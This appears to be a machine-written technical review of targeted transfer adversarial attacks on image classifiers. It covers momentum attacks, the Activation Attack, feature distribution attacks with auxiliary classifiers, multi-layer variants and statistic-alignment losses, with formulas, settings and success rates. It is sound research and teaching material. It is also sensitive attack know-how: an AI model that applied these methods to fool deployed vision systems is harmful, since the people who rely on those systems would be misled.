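# Targeted adversarial attacks that transfer by imitating a target class's features: feature-distribution attacks and perturbation generators

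## What a targeted transfer attack is and how its success is counted

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, the alteration is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels, and a person can still recognise what the picture shows. An adversarial example built against one network often fools others too, including some with quite different designs. Researchers call this property transferability, and an attack that relies on it a transfer attack.

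In a targeted transfer attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and the second network has to output exactly that label, whereas in an untargeted attack any wrong label counts. Targeted transfer is much harder, and for some years it hardly worked. Two families of methods then did far better than the early attacks, both by adding to the picture features that networks associate with the chosen class. This is interesting beyond security because, if a pattern fitted to one network makes a very different network output the same chosen label, the two presumably represent that class in partly similar ways, though how similar is a harder question.

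### The attacker, the networks and the budget

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a viaduct so that networks would label it "window screen". They then sent it to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. The service had returned labels such as "bridge", "arch" and "river" for the original photograph, but it returned "window", "wall" and "decoration" for the altered one.

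The attacker builds the attack on one network, the surrogate model, and a separate network, the victim model, receives the finished picture. The target class is "window screen". Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class. In outline, both networks pass a picture through a stack of layers. The activations that an intermediate layer computes for the picture are that layer's feature map. The last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

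The threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is typical of transfer attacks. The attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients, but none of the victim's, and sends the victim no queries while building the attack. A white-box attacker would have full access to the victim, and a query attacker could adjust the image after each response.

The attacker usually does know something about the victim. In most experiments the surrogate and the victim have the same training data and labels, both from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The Clarifai test is one of the exceptions, since the service used its own labels. Liu and colleagues therefore judged by eye whether the labels it returned were close to the target. They counted 18% of the targeted images built on four networks at once as close, against 2% of those built on a single network.

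The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value (an l-infinity bound). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual ε is 16, about 6% of the range. This conventional limit is fairly generous to the attacker. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also includes targeted tests at ε = 4, but as an overly strict stress test. Early work was looser still. Liu and colleagues set no per-pixel limit, and their targeted perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on one surrogate and 30 on several, whereas a per-pixel limit of 16 would keep that size at or below 16.

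The same few networks come up again and again:

- ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. It is the default surrogate.
- DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. It serves as both surrogate and victim.
- VGG-16 and VGG-19 are plain stacks of small convolutions without skip connections, and mostly serve as victims.
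- Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side. Attacks from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 transfer to it poorly.
- ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate the patches by attention. They are the usual test of transfer to a really different architecture.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and reran many of them under one protocol that fairly represents current practice. It uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, convolutional networks and transformers as victims, ε = 16, and 1,000 test images, each with an assigned target class. The choice of surrogate matters a good deal, and may affect the score as much as the attack method does. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, got lower transfer from VGG-16 and Inception-v3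 than from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and suggested that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 may help. In the tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, changing the surrogate under the customary protocol was enough to produce high targeted success.

### The basic iterative attack

Nearly everything later is a modification of one loop, so it is worth having in full. Let $x$ be the original picture, $x_i$ the picture after $i$ steps, and $y_t$ the target class. The attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the surrogate moves toward the target class. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_t$ that the surrogate gives the target class. With logits $z_j$,

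$$J(x_i, y_t) = -\log p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Starting from $x_0 = x$ and $g_0 = 0$, each step computes

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i, y_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_i, y_t) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big)$$

The attacker feeds the photograph of the viaduct to ResNet-50, which gives "window screen" a probability near zero, so the loss is large. Running the network backwards gives the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour picture. The attacker divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because its scale varies a lot from step to step, and adds the result to a running total $g$. Every pixel value then moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss, as given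 by the sign of $g$, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. That makes sense when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, since moving one less doesn't allow another to move more. Finally, clipping pulls back any value that has drifted more than ε from the original or left the range 0 to 255.

The minus sign is what makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack uses the loss for the true label and climbs it.

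The running total is the momentum term, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They argue that a plain iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradient into small regions of the input space where only that network goes wrong, and that accumulated gradients keep the direction steadier and carry the image past those regions. They used a decay factor μ of 1.0, which adds up all the past gradients, and ten steps of α = 1.6. Ten such steps cannot exceed the budget of 16, so their version does not need clipping to the budget, though longer runs do. In untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 on its successor Inception-v4, momentum raised the error rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. The method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, and the competition's 1,000-image development set became the usual test set.

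### Error rate and targeted success rate

Suppose an attacker sends a victim model 1,000 altered pictures, each with its own target class. The model mislabels 450 of them, and 20 of those get the label the attacker chose. The error rate is 45% and the targeted success rate is 2%. A paper that reported only the error rate would make a failed targeted attack look fairly successful.

A victim model that picked among ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random would choose the target about 0.1% of the time. This is only a rough baseline for targeted success rates, because wrong labels cluster on certain classes. When Liu and colleagues moved a picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label from all three of their ResNets was "orange". An attack that happened to target "orange" for that picture would have seemed more effective than it was. Success rates therefore depend partly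 on how a study chooses its target classes. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by hand to be far in meaning from the true label, while other studies draw them at random.

Definitions also vary in ways that move the numbers.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) counts only images that both the surrogate and the victim classify correctly before the attack. Without that filter, images that the victim already misclassifies inflate the error rate. They have little effect on the targeted success rate because, without an attack, the victim rarely mistakes an image for the attacker's target class.

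Other papers use a conditional rate, whose denominator includes only the pictures that succeeded on the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer this way. The two rates are equal when an attack always succeeds on the surrogate, but they can differ when it doesn't. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, the input-diversity-based adaptive attack reaches the target class for 34.3% of pictures on ResNet-50, its surrogate, and for 19.4% on VGG-16. Its conditional rate on VGG-16 could be as high as 57% (19.4/34.3).

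That benchmark's figures can also mislead in two ways. It defines attack success as the misclassification rate, but its figures for targeted attacks must be targeted success rates, because they are almost all close to zero against an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples as a defence), where the untargeted attacks score about 40%. Its average for each attack also includes the surrogate, the network on which the attack was built. The self-universality attack averages 10.8% over thirteen networks and defences, but that includes 100% on its surrogate, ResNet-50. Without ResNet-50, the average is 3.4%.

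### Why the early attacks missed the target class

Inkawhich and colleagues ran the momentum attack as a baseline, at ε = 16 with ten steps and a random target class for each picture. These were the results on victims the attack had not used:

| Surrogate → victim | Error rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 46.7% | 1.3% |
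| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 48.6% | 1.4% |

The perturbations caused many errors, but rarely the intended one. Of the pictures that the victim models mislabelled, between 3% and 7% got the chosen label. That is still well above chance, so some trace of the target class did transfer, but too little to be useful to an attacker.

Liu and colleagues had seen the same thing earlier on 100 images. The network that the targeted images were built for classified all of them as the target class, but the other networks did so 0% to 4% of the time. Larger perturbations did not help.

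Their geometric measurements partly explain this. For most pictures, the gradients of two different networks are nearly at right angles, so the direction that most quickly raises the score for "window screen" in one network barely changes it in another. Untargeted attacks still transfer because the regions in which different networks give the correct label have similar borders, so a large enough change moves the picture out of all of them. A targeted attack has to move the picture into a region that each network gives the chosen label. In one flat slice through the input space around the anemone fish picture, no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, and far from the original picture the networks often assigned different labels to the same points.

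Inkawhich and colleagues blame the output layer for the poor transfer. The loop above only tries to raise the surrogate's final score for the target class. With 150,000 pixel values to adjust, it can do that in many ways, and the steepest may exploit how this particular network combines its features at the end, which another network may do differently. On this account, the attack overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The loop also ran for only ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues later got far better transfer from the same kind of loop by using the raw logit as the loss and running it for hundreds of steps.

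An older way to improve transfer is to attack several surrogates at once, so that the quirks of any one matter less. Liu and colleagues used this method to get targeted images to transfer in large numbers for the first time. They built images on four networks and tested them on a fifth, reaching the target class on 38% to 46% of pictures when the fifth was a ResNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Attacks on a ResNet had an advantage because the four surrogates always included two other ResNets. Dong and colleagues combined six surrogates with momentum and tripled the perturbation limit to 48, but reached the target class on only 11% to 18% of pictures for ordinarily trained victims and under 1% for adversarially trained ones.

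### Two ways of aiming at the class

If the trouble is that many kinds of perturbation can produce a high output score on one network, the attacker can set a more specific goal, such as making the picture resemble the target class inside the surrogate. The attacker chooses an intermediate layer, finds out what its feature maps typically look like for pictures of window screens, and perturbs the picture of the viaduct until its feature map resembles one of them. Inkawhich and colleagues built their feature distribution attack on this principle. The loop stays the same and only the loss changes. The attack should transfer if some features in the middle of the network belong to the task of recognising window screens more than to ResNet-50 in particular, because another network would then respond to them as well.

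The other approach is to train a second network, a perturbation generator, to produce the perturbations instead of optimising each picture separately. The generator takes in a photograph and outputs a pattern within the perturbation budget. During training, the surrogate scores the perturbed photograph, and the attacker adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels. After training, perturbing a new picture takes one forward pass. Attackers hope that training on many thousands of photographs will keep the generator from relying on the quirks of any one of them and make it find features of the target class that work on all of them. This doesn't guarantee transfer to another network, because the generator can still overfit the surrogate.

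Unlike the plain loop, both approaches need additional images and training before the attack can start, usually with separate training for each target class. This is why Zhao and colleagues call such attacks resource-intensive.

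## Steering one layer's features toward a target class

The most direct way to give a picture the features of a window screen is to copy the feature map of one photograph of a window screen. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* and named the method the Activation Attack. It worked well on networks with ten classes but hardly at all on networks with a thousand. The feature distribution attack, which the same group published a year later, replaces the single photograph with a small classifier trained on all the training photographs of the class.

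### The Activation Attack

The attacker picks a layer $l$ of the surrogate and a photograph $x^*$ of the target class. Let $f_l(x)$ be the feature map of picture $x$ at that layer, flattened into one long list of numbers. The loss is the Euclidean distance between the two feature maps:

$$J_{AA}(x_i) = \lVert f_l(x^*) - f_l(x_i) \rVert_2$$

The rest is the usual ten-step momentum loop. The gradient starts at layer $l$, so it does not depend on the later layers, and the loss contains no class label. The attacker assumes that the later layers will classify an image with window-screen features as a window screen.

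The group chose $x^*$ from a library of 20 random photographs per ImageNet class, using the one whose feature map was furthest from the original picture's. They ran the attack on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 0.07 of the pixel range (about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale). The targeted success rates below are for the best layer of DenseNet-121. The surrogate's own figures come from the *Supplemental Material* of Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019).

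| Dataset | Attack | On DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | On ResNet-50 (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Momentum attack | 99.05% | 42.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 99.76% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | Momentum attack | 99.99% | 2.25% |
| ImageNet | Activation Attack | 20.08% | 2.57% |

On ImageNet, the Activation Attack made ResNet-50 mislabel 81% of the pictures, against 48% for the momentum attack, but it was barely better at producing the chosen label. Even that small lead may not be real. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, reran both attacks with 20 steps on 5,000 pictures, and the Activation Attack reached the target class less often than the momentum attack on all twelve pairings of four ImageNet networks. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, for example, it succeeded on 1.78% of pictures and the momentum attack on 2.44%.

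### Why one photograph is a poor stand-in for a class

The table's surrogate column shows that on ImageNet the Activation Attack missed the target class four times out of five on the network it was optimised against, so it often failed even without transfer. When its images did reach the target class on DenseNet-121, 8.63% of them also reached it on ResNet-50, against 2.25% for the momentum attack. The successful images may have been the easier ones, but the result suggests that feature-level changes transfer better if the attacker can first get the image into the target class.

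Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the attack does poorly on ImageNet because it aims at a single photograph. ImageNet networks have far more classes and a much larger feature space than CIFAR-10 networks, so with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, moving closer to one example isn't enough to cross into its class. They also compared the angles between feature maps of the same class and of different classes, and found no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet-121 where the classes separated well. The feature maps close to that of one window-screen photograph may therefore well belong to other classes.

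Euclidean distance is also sensitive to where objects are in the picture, because it compares two feature maps position by position and a convolutional feature map keeps the picture's rough layout. Gao and colleagues give the example of a picture with a cat on the left and a target class of "dog". A photograph with a dog on the right is further from it than one with a dog on the left, although both are equally good examples of the class. The rule of picking the furthest photograph will tend to select the dog on the right, and the attack then uses part of its budget to move features across the picture.

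The choice of target class also matters a lot. When Gao and colleagues targeted the label with the second-highest confidence instead of a random one, the Activation Attack went from 1.78% to 18.86% on the same pair of networks. The attack seems able to move an image into a nearby class but not a distant one.

Inkawhich and colleagues proposed aiming next at the average feature map of many photographs, but they trained a classifier instead.

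### Replacing the photograph with a classifier

The feature distribution attack, or FDA, has four steps.

1. The attacker freezes the surrogate, so that its weights never change, and chooses a layer $l$ and a target class $c$.
2. The attacker runs ImageNet's training photographs through the surrogate as far as layer $l$, and trains a separate network on the resulting feature maps. This is the auxiliary classifier, $h_{l,c}$. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output, which is the probability that a feature map came from a photograph of class $c$.
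3. The attacker cuts the surrogate off after layer $l$ and attaches the auxiliary classifier. The result is a single network that takes in a picture and outputs one probability.
4. The attacker runs the usual ten-step momentum loop on this joined network. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so each step makes the feature map look more like the target class to the auxiliary classifier.

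The training batches need some care. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs of each class among 1.28 million, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.9% of the time. In a follow-up, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, sampled the photographs so that each batch held about as many positives as negatives. With such batches, a perfectly trained classifier that outputs the probability $p$ satisfies

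$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P\big(f_l(x) \mid c\big)}{P\big(f_l(x) \mid \text{not } c\big)}$$

Raising $p$ therefore moves the feature map toward whatever distinguishes window screens from everything else, but not necessarily toward feature maps that are common among real window screens. The name "feature distribution" slightly overstates what the method does. In principle, the attack could find a feature map that the auxiliary classifier scores highly but that no real photograph would produce. It would then overfit the auxiliary classifier, as the momentum attack is thought to overfit the output layer. The transfer rates suggest that this isn't a crippling problem, though the method has no safeguard against it.

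The auxiliary classifier gives a fairly clear advantage over the Activation Attack. It has learned from over a thousand window screens in different places, sizes and lighting, and the loss doesn't require a screen in one particular corner.

### Three objectives

Inkawhich and colleagues tested three versions. Let $p_l(c \mid x) = h_{l,c}(f_l(x))$ be the auxiliary classifier's output, $\delta$ the perturbation, $y_s$ the true class and $y_t$ the target class. Plain FDA is

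$$\max_\delta \; p_l(y_t \mid x+\delta)$$

FDA+ms ("minimise source") also pushes the picture out of its true class:

$$\max_\delta \; \lambda\, p_l(y_t \mid x+\delta) - (1-\lambda)\, p_l(y_s \mid x+\delta), \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

With this λ, making the photograph of the viaduct more like a window screen, the target class, counts four times as much as making it less like a viaduct, its true class. Making it less like a viaduct requires an auxiliary classifier for viaducts as well.

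FDA+fd ("feature disruption") rewards any movement away from the original feature map, whatever the direction:

$$\max_\delta \; p_l(y_t \mid x+\delta) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2}, \qquad \eta = 10^{-6}$$

The fraction is the distance the feature map has moved, relative to its original length. The group found both weights by experiment.

### Tests on ten classes and on a thousand

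Modelling every class at every layer would have taken too much computation, so the group began with ten ImageNet classes drawn at random, including "grey owl", "fire truck" and "parachute". They probed 38 layers across DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with 380 auxiliary classifiers, one per class at each layer. They then attacked each validation photograph from these ten classes toward the other nine. Limiting the targets to ten did not make the task much easier, because the victim models still classified images among all 1,000 labels.

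FDA+fd had the highest targeted success rate, followed by FDA+ms and then plain FDA, and all three did much better than the Activation Attack and the momentum attack. From its best layer, FDA+fd averaged 34% over the two victims with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 18% with ResNet-50. The best layers were in the middle of the network, and for a given surrogate the best layer was the same for every victim tested. Plain FDA caused fewer errors overall than the Activation Attack, so copying one photograph's features evidently works well for causing errors but poorly for steering them to the target class.

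For the larger test, the group trained auxiliary classifiers for all 1,000 classes at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and the best layer of ResNet-50. They gave each picture a random target class and averaged the results over four random sets of 10,000 pictures, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Each cell gives the targeted success rate, with the error rate in brackets.

| Surrogate → victim | Momentum attack | FDA | FDA+ms | FDA+fd |
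|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.2% (45.5%) | 18.1% (64.3%) | 23.4% (91.9%) | 30.9% (81.7%) |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 1.4% (48.6%) | 15.5% (64.9%) | 21.7% (91.9%) | 29.0% (81.2%) |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 2.9% (44.3%) | 12.6% (56.4%) | 15.9% (87.3%) | 24.3% (82.6%) |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 1.3% (46.7%) | 6.9% (54.6%) | 10.2% (85.3%) | 15.9% (78.9%) |

This is a reasonable check on the smaller test, because the group had chosen the layers and weights using ten classes, and 990 of the classes here were new. FDA+fd averages 30% from DenseNet-121 and 20% from ResNet-50, close to the earlier 34% and 18%.

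From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, about 28% of the errors plain FDA caused were predictions of the target class, compared with 5% for the momentum attack. FDA+ms raised the error rate by 28 percentage points over plain FDA but the targeted success rate by only 5, so most of the extra errors went to other classes. FDA+fd caused fewer errors than FDA+ms, but 38% of its errors were predictions of the target class. That's a little odd, since only the term added in FDA+ms uses class information.

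The follow-up paper reruns FDA+fd from a single layer, with smaller auxiliary classifiers and 75,000 attacks for each pair of networks. Success rates were lower this time, at 20.4% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 and 19.4% in the other direction. The momentum attack scored almost the same as before (2.3% and 3.0%), so harder images don't explain the drop. Inkawhich and colleagues also used a slightly earlier layer of DenseNet-121, which makes its results harder to compare. The ResNet-50 layer was the same, so the fall from 24.3% to 19.4% probably comes from the new auxiliary classifiers or from other settings, such as an η ten times larger. Success also varied a lot by victim network. From DenseNet-121, the attack reached 35.3% on the larger DenseNet-201 but only 10.7% on MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones.

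### What a weight of one millionth can do

Adding the disruption term raises targeted success from 18.1% to 30.9%, even though its weight η is 10⁻⁶, a value that looks like a mistake. The probability it is added to runs from 0 to 1, and the term contributes only a few millionths unless the feature map changes by many times its original length. Inkawhich and colleagues reason that it helps to push a picture far from its starting point. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how a term with so small a weight could have this effect.

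The likely explanation is saturation. This is an inference from the update rule, not something the group measured. Let $z$ be the auxiliary classifier's raw score, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The attack minimises

$$-\log p \;-\; \eta\, r$$

where $r$ is the relative distance moved. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to $z$ has size $1-p$. At the start $p$ is close to 0, the slope is close to 1, and the disruption term is irrelevant. As the feature map comes to look like a window screen, $p$ approaches 1 and the slope collapses. At $z = 14$ it is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, smaller than η. From roughly that point on (the exact point depends on how steeply $z$ and $r$ change with the features), the disruption term makes up much of the gradient that is left.

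That remaining gradient is tiny, but the momentum loop rescales every gradient, so a gradient of one millionth has as much effect as a gradient of one. On this reading, η acts as a switch between two stages. The attack first moves the picture into the target class. Once the auxiliary classifier gives that class a probability of 1 to five or six decimal places, the attack uses the remaining steps to move the feature map further from where it began.

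Some evidence fits this explanation. The follow-up paper describes the attacked feature maps as looking like the target class with nearly 100% probability, which is what saturation would produce. The disruption term is also strong by itself, slightly outperforming the group's other methods as an untargeted attack from DenseNet-121. In the rerun from ResNet-50 with the larger η, the error rate rose from 82.6% to 90.3% while targeted success fell, as expected if the switch happened earlier.

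However, "nearly 100%" could mean 99%, where the classifier's slope is still ten thousand times larger than η. The account also depends on the attack using the logarithmic loss, as the group describes. If the attack maximised $p$ itself, as the formula for FDA+fd is written, the slope would be $p(1-p)$, which is tiny at the start as well, so the disruption term could steer the first steps too. Logging the size of the two gradients at each of the ten steps would settle the question with little extra computation.

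### The weak surrogate

VGG-19 hardly worked as a surrogate. At its best layer, FDA+fd averaged 2.3% targeted success in the ten-class test, and the thousand-class test left VGG-19 out. On ResNet-50, the attack caused errors 15 percentage points more often than the best baseline, but its targeted success rate was only 2 points higher.

VGG-19 is weak only as a surrogate. As a victim it is about as easy to attack as ResNet-50, with success rates of 29.0% and 30.9% respectively for attacks from DenseNet-121. Perturbations that add target-class features to DenseNet-121 therefore also affect VGG-19, but those made on VGG-19 have little effect on the other networks. The weakness also appears in attacks that don't use auxiliary classifiers. From VGG-19 to ResNet-50, Gao and colleagues got 0.16% for the Activation Attack and 0.68% for the momentum attack, both well below the figures from DenseNet-121.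 On CIFAR-10, however, the Activation Attack from VGG-19 reached 55.64% on ResNet-50, so the architecture can work as a surrogate. Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that VGG-19 separates the ImageNet classes less cleanly than the other two networks do.

### What the auxiliary classifiers cost

These auxiliary classifiers are small only in a relative sense. The best DenseNet-121 layer is the end of the third dense block, where a 224 × 224 image has shrunk to a 14 × 14 grid. The block receives 256 channels and each of its 24 layers adds 32, which makes 1,024. The flattened feature map therefore has 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 numbers, and connecting each of them to 200 hidden units takes about 40.1 million weights. The rest of the classifier adds only about 40,000.

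Each auxiliary classifier for DenseNet-121 has about 40 million weights, five times as many as the network itself, which has about 8 million. ResNet-50's best layer has a map of the same size, so its classifiers are just as large. Classifiers for all 1,000 classes would have 40 billion weights per surrogate, or about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the cut came after the pooling step that follows the block, the map would be 512 × 7 × 7 and each classifier would need only 5 million weights, but the group's list of layers suggests the larger map. Fitting 40 million weights with only 1,300 positive examples may also lead to overfitting.

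The follow-up paper replaced this design with two convolutional layers of 128 filters each, both followed by pooling, and a single output unit. For a 1,024 × 14 × 14 feature map, this classifier has about 1.3 million weights, thirty times fewer than the earlier one. Each classifier trained on 8,000 batches of 64 feature maps, so one target class requires running 512,000 images through part of the surrogate, less than half a pass over ImageNet's training set. Covering all 1,000 classes takes about 400 passes, unless the attacker stores and reuses the feature maps. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch usually takes around 90 passes.

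Gao and colleagues count this computation as a main drawback of the method, while Inkawhich and colleagues say each classifier takes very little computation and that all of them can train in parallel. Both are right, depending on how many classes the attacker wants to target. Someone who only wants pictures labelled "window screen" needs one classifier, while someone who wants any class on demand needs a thousand. Once a classifier is trained, each picture takes ten passes forward and back through part of a network. FDA+ms needs still more computation, because it also needs a classifier for the true class of every picture. The other extension needs less and has the best targeted success.

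Neither count includes the search for the best layer. An attacker with a new surrogate has to train classifiers at each candidate depth (the group tried 14 in DenseNet-121) and test the resulting images on a second network of their own. Since the best layer does not seem to depend on the victim, one search per surrogate should be enough.

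## Steering several layers at once, and matching feature statistics directly

Single-layer FDA changes the features at a middle layer of the surrogate, but the later layers often don't turn that change into the target label. For example, an auxiliary classifier can assign a probability near 1 to "window screen" from a feature map in the middle of ResNet-50 while ResNet-50 outputs some other label. To address this, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked several layers together, including the output, in their follow-up paper.

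### Several layers and an output term

The attacker trains an auxiliary classifier for the target class at each of N layers, using the small convolutional design throughout, and attaches them all to the frozen surrogate. One pass through the surrogate then gives N probabilities as well as the surrogate's own output. The full attack, FDA(N)+xent, looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

$$\sum_{l \in L} \lambda_l \left[ p_l(y_t \mid x+\delta) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2} \right] - \gamma\, J(x+\delta, y_t)$$

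Here $L$ is the set of N layers, each with weight $\lambda_l = 1/N$. The bracket is the objective of FDA+fd, and $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class ("xent" is short for cross-entropy). Without the last term, the attack is FDA(N). The attack again takes ten momentum steps at ε = 16.

The output term's weight γ is only 10⁻⁴. If saturation explains how the even smaller η can matter, it probably explains how γ can too. The output term would dominate once the auxiliary classifiers are certain to about four decimal places, and the disruption term only once the output is nearly settled as well. Adding the output term would therefore leave fewer steps in which the disruption term dominates. This fits the drop in error rate from 90.3% to 84.4% when the output term is added to a single-layer attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

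### Finding the layers once

There are many possible layer sets, so Inkawhich and colleagues searched greedily. They started with the best single layer, then repeatedly added whichever remaining layer worked best with those already chosen. Choosing five of ResNet-50's 14 candidate layers this way takes 60 trials, whereas trying every set of five would take 2,002. Each trial attacked the same 200 held-out photographs, and the gains levelled off at five layers.

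The search requires a victim network to score against. Inkawhich and colleagues used DenseNet-121 as the victim for ResNet-50 and vice versa, then reused the selected layers against all the other networks.

The results for those two pairs therefore come from layers chosen to work on that same victim, though on different photographs. Results for the other victims are a cleaner test.

### What each addition contributes

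For each pair of networks, the group attacked 15,000 photographs toward five random classes each. Against the momentum attack's 3.0% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 2.3% in the other direction, FDA(N) had these targeted success rates:

| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | with output term | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | with output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
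| 2 | 28.4% | 51.7% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.1% | 57.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 38.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% | 50.1% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding only the output term works slightly better than adding four extra layers (40.3% against 38.6%), and it takes almost no extra computation because the surrogate already produces an output. Combining the two additions works better than using either alone, which suggests that they don't simply fix the same fault.

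On DenseNet-121, by contrast, the second and third layers add about two points between them, and then the fourth doubles the success rate. That fourth layer is in the network's last dense block, much deeper than the other four. Adding it cuts the output term's contribution from between 17 and 20 points to about 6. On ResNet-50, where the search never picked a layer from the last group of blocks, the output term still adds 19 points with five layers. A deep layer and the output term therefore seem to do much the same job of carrying the target-class features through to the end of the network. Inkawhich and colleagues didn't test this separately, so it is only an inference from their table.

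With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack using five layers and the output term reached 43.5% on VGG-16, 51.6% on ResNet-152 and 22.9% on MobileNetV2. With DenseNet-121, it reached 48.0% on VGG-16, 24.4% on MobileNetV2 and 77.1% on DenseNet-201, a larger version of the surrogate. The search did not use any of these victims, so the gain over the momentum attack, which reached 1.5% on VGG-16 from ResNet-50, is not an artefact of tuning. ResNet-152 was slightly harder to attack from ResNet-50 than DenseNet-121 was, even though it belongs to the surrogate's family.

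### More layers or more surrogates

An attacker could also add surrogates to make the perturbation less specific to one network. Inkawhich and colleagues compared this with attacking several layers of a single surrogate. They grew an ensemble from one network to five, adding DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 in that order, and attacked the outputs with the momentum loop. FDA(N)+xent on a single surrogate beat the ensemble by a wide margin in almost every case.

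Adding networks to the ensemble improved the attack unevenly. Success against VGG-16 rose sharply when VGG-19 was added, and success against ResNet-50 rose sharply with each of the two other ResNets. Adding a network seems to help mostly when it resembles the victim, which the attacker can't count on, whereas adding a layer helped against every victim.

The ensemble attack needs less preparation, since it uses only networks that anyone can download. The five-layer attack needs five auxiliary classifiers per target class, and training them for the label "window screen" alone takes about two passes over ImageNet's training set. The ensemble attack was also weak for its kind, because it ran for only ten steps with the cross-entropy loss. The group left combining several layers with several surrogates to future work.

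The attack succeeds more often if the attacker can also query the victim a limited number of times. P-RGF, an existing method, estimates the victim's gradient from its responses, starting from a direction that a transfer attack supplies. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, starting from the FDA(5)+xent direction raised the success rate from 57.9% to 70.5% with 100 queries and to 92.9% with 2,000. Starting from the momentum attack's direction, the success rate reached only 14.9% with 2,000 queries. So even when an FDA(5)+xent perturbation fails, it usually seems to point in a useful direction.

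### Matching statistics without a classifier

Gao and colleagues did without FDA's classifiers, which are the most computationally demanding part of that method. Their attack imitates the features of a single photograph of the target class, as the Activation Attack does, but its losses compare summary statistics that ignore position instead of comparing the two feature maps position by position.

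A feature map with $N$ channels and $M$ positions can be read as $M$ separate vectors of $N$ numbers, one for each place in the picture. Let $s_1, \dots, s_M$ be these vectors for the attacked picture and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ those for the target photograph. The Pair-wise Alignment Attack treats them as samples from two distributions and minimises an estimate of the distance between the distributions, the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

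$$\mathcal{L}_P = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two vectors are. The loss is small when vectors from the viaduct picture are as similar to vectors from the window-screen photograph as vectors within the same picture are to one another. Gao and colleagues tried three kernels: linear, $s^{\top}t$; polynomial, $(s^{\top}t + c)^2$; and Gaussian, $\exp(-\lVert s-t\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$.

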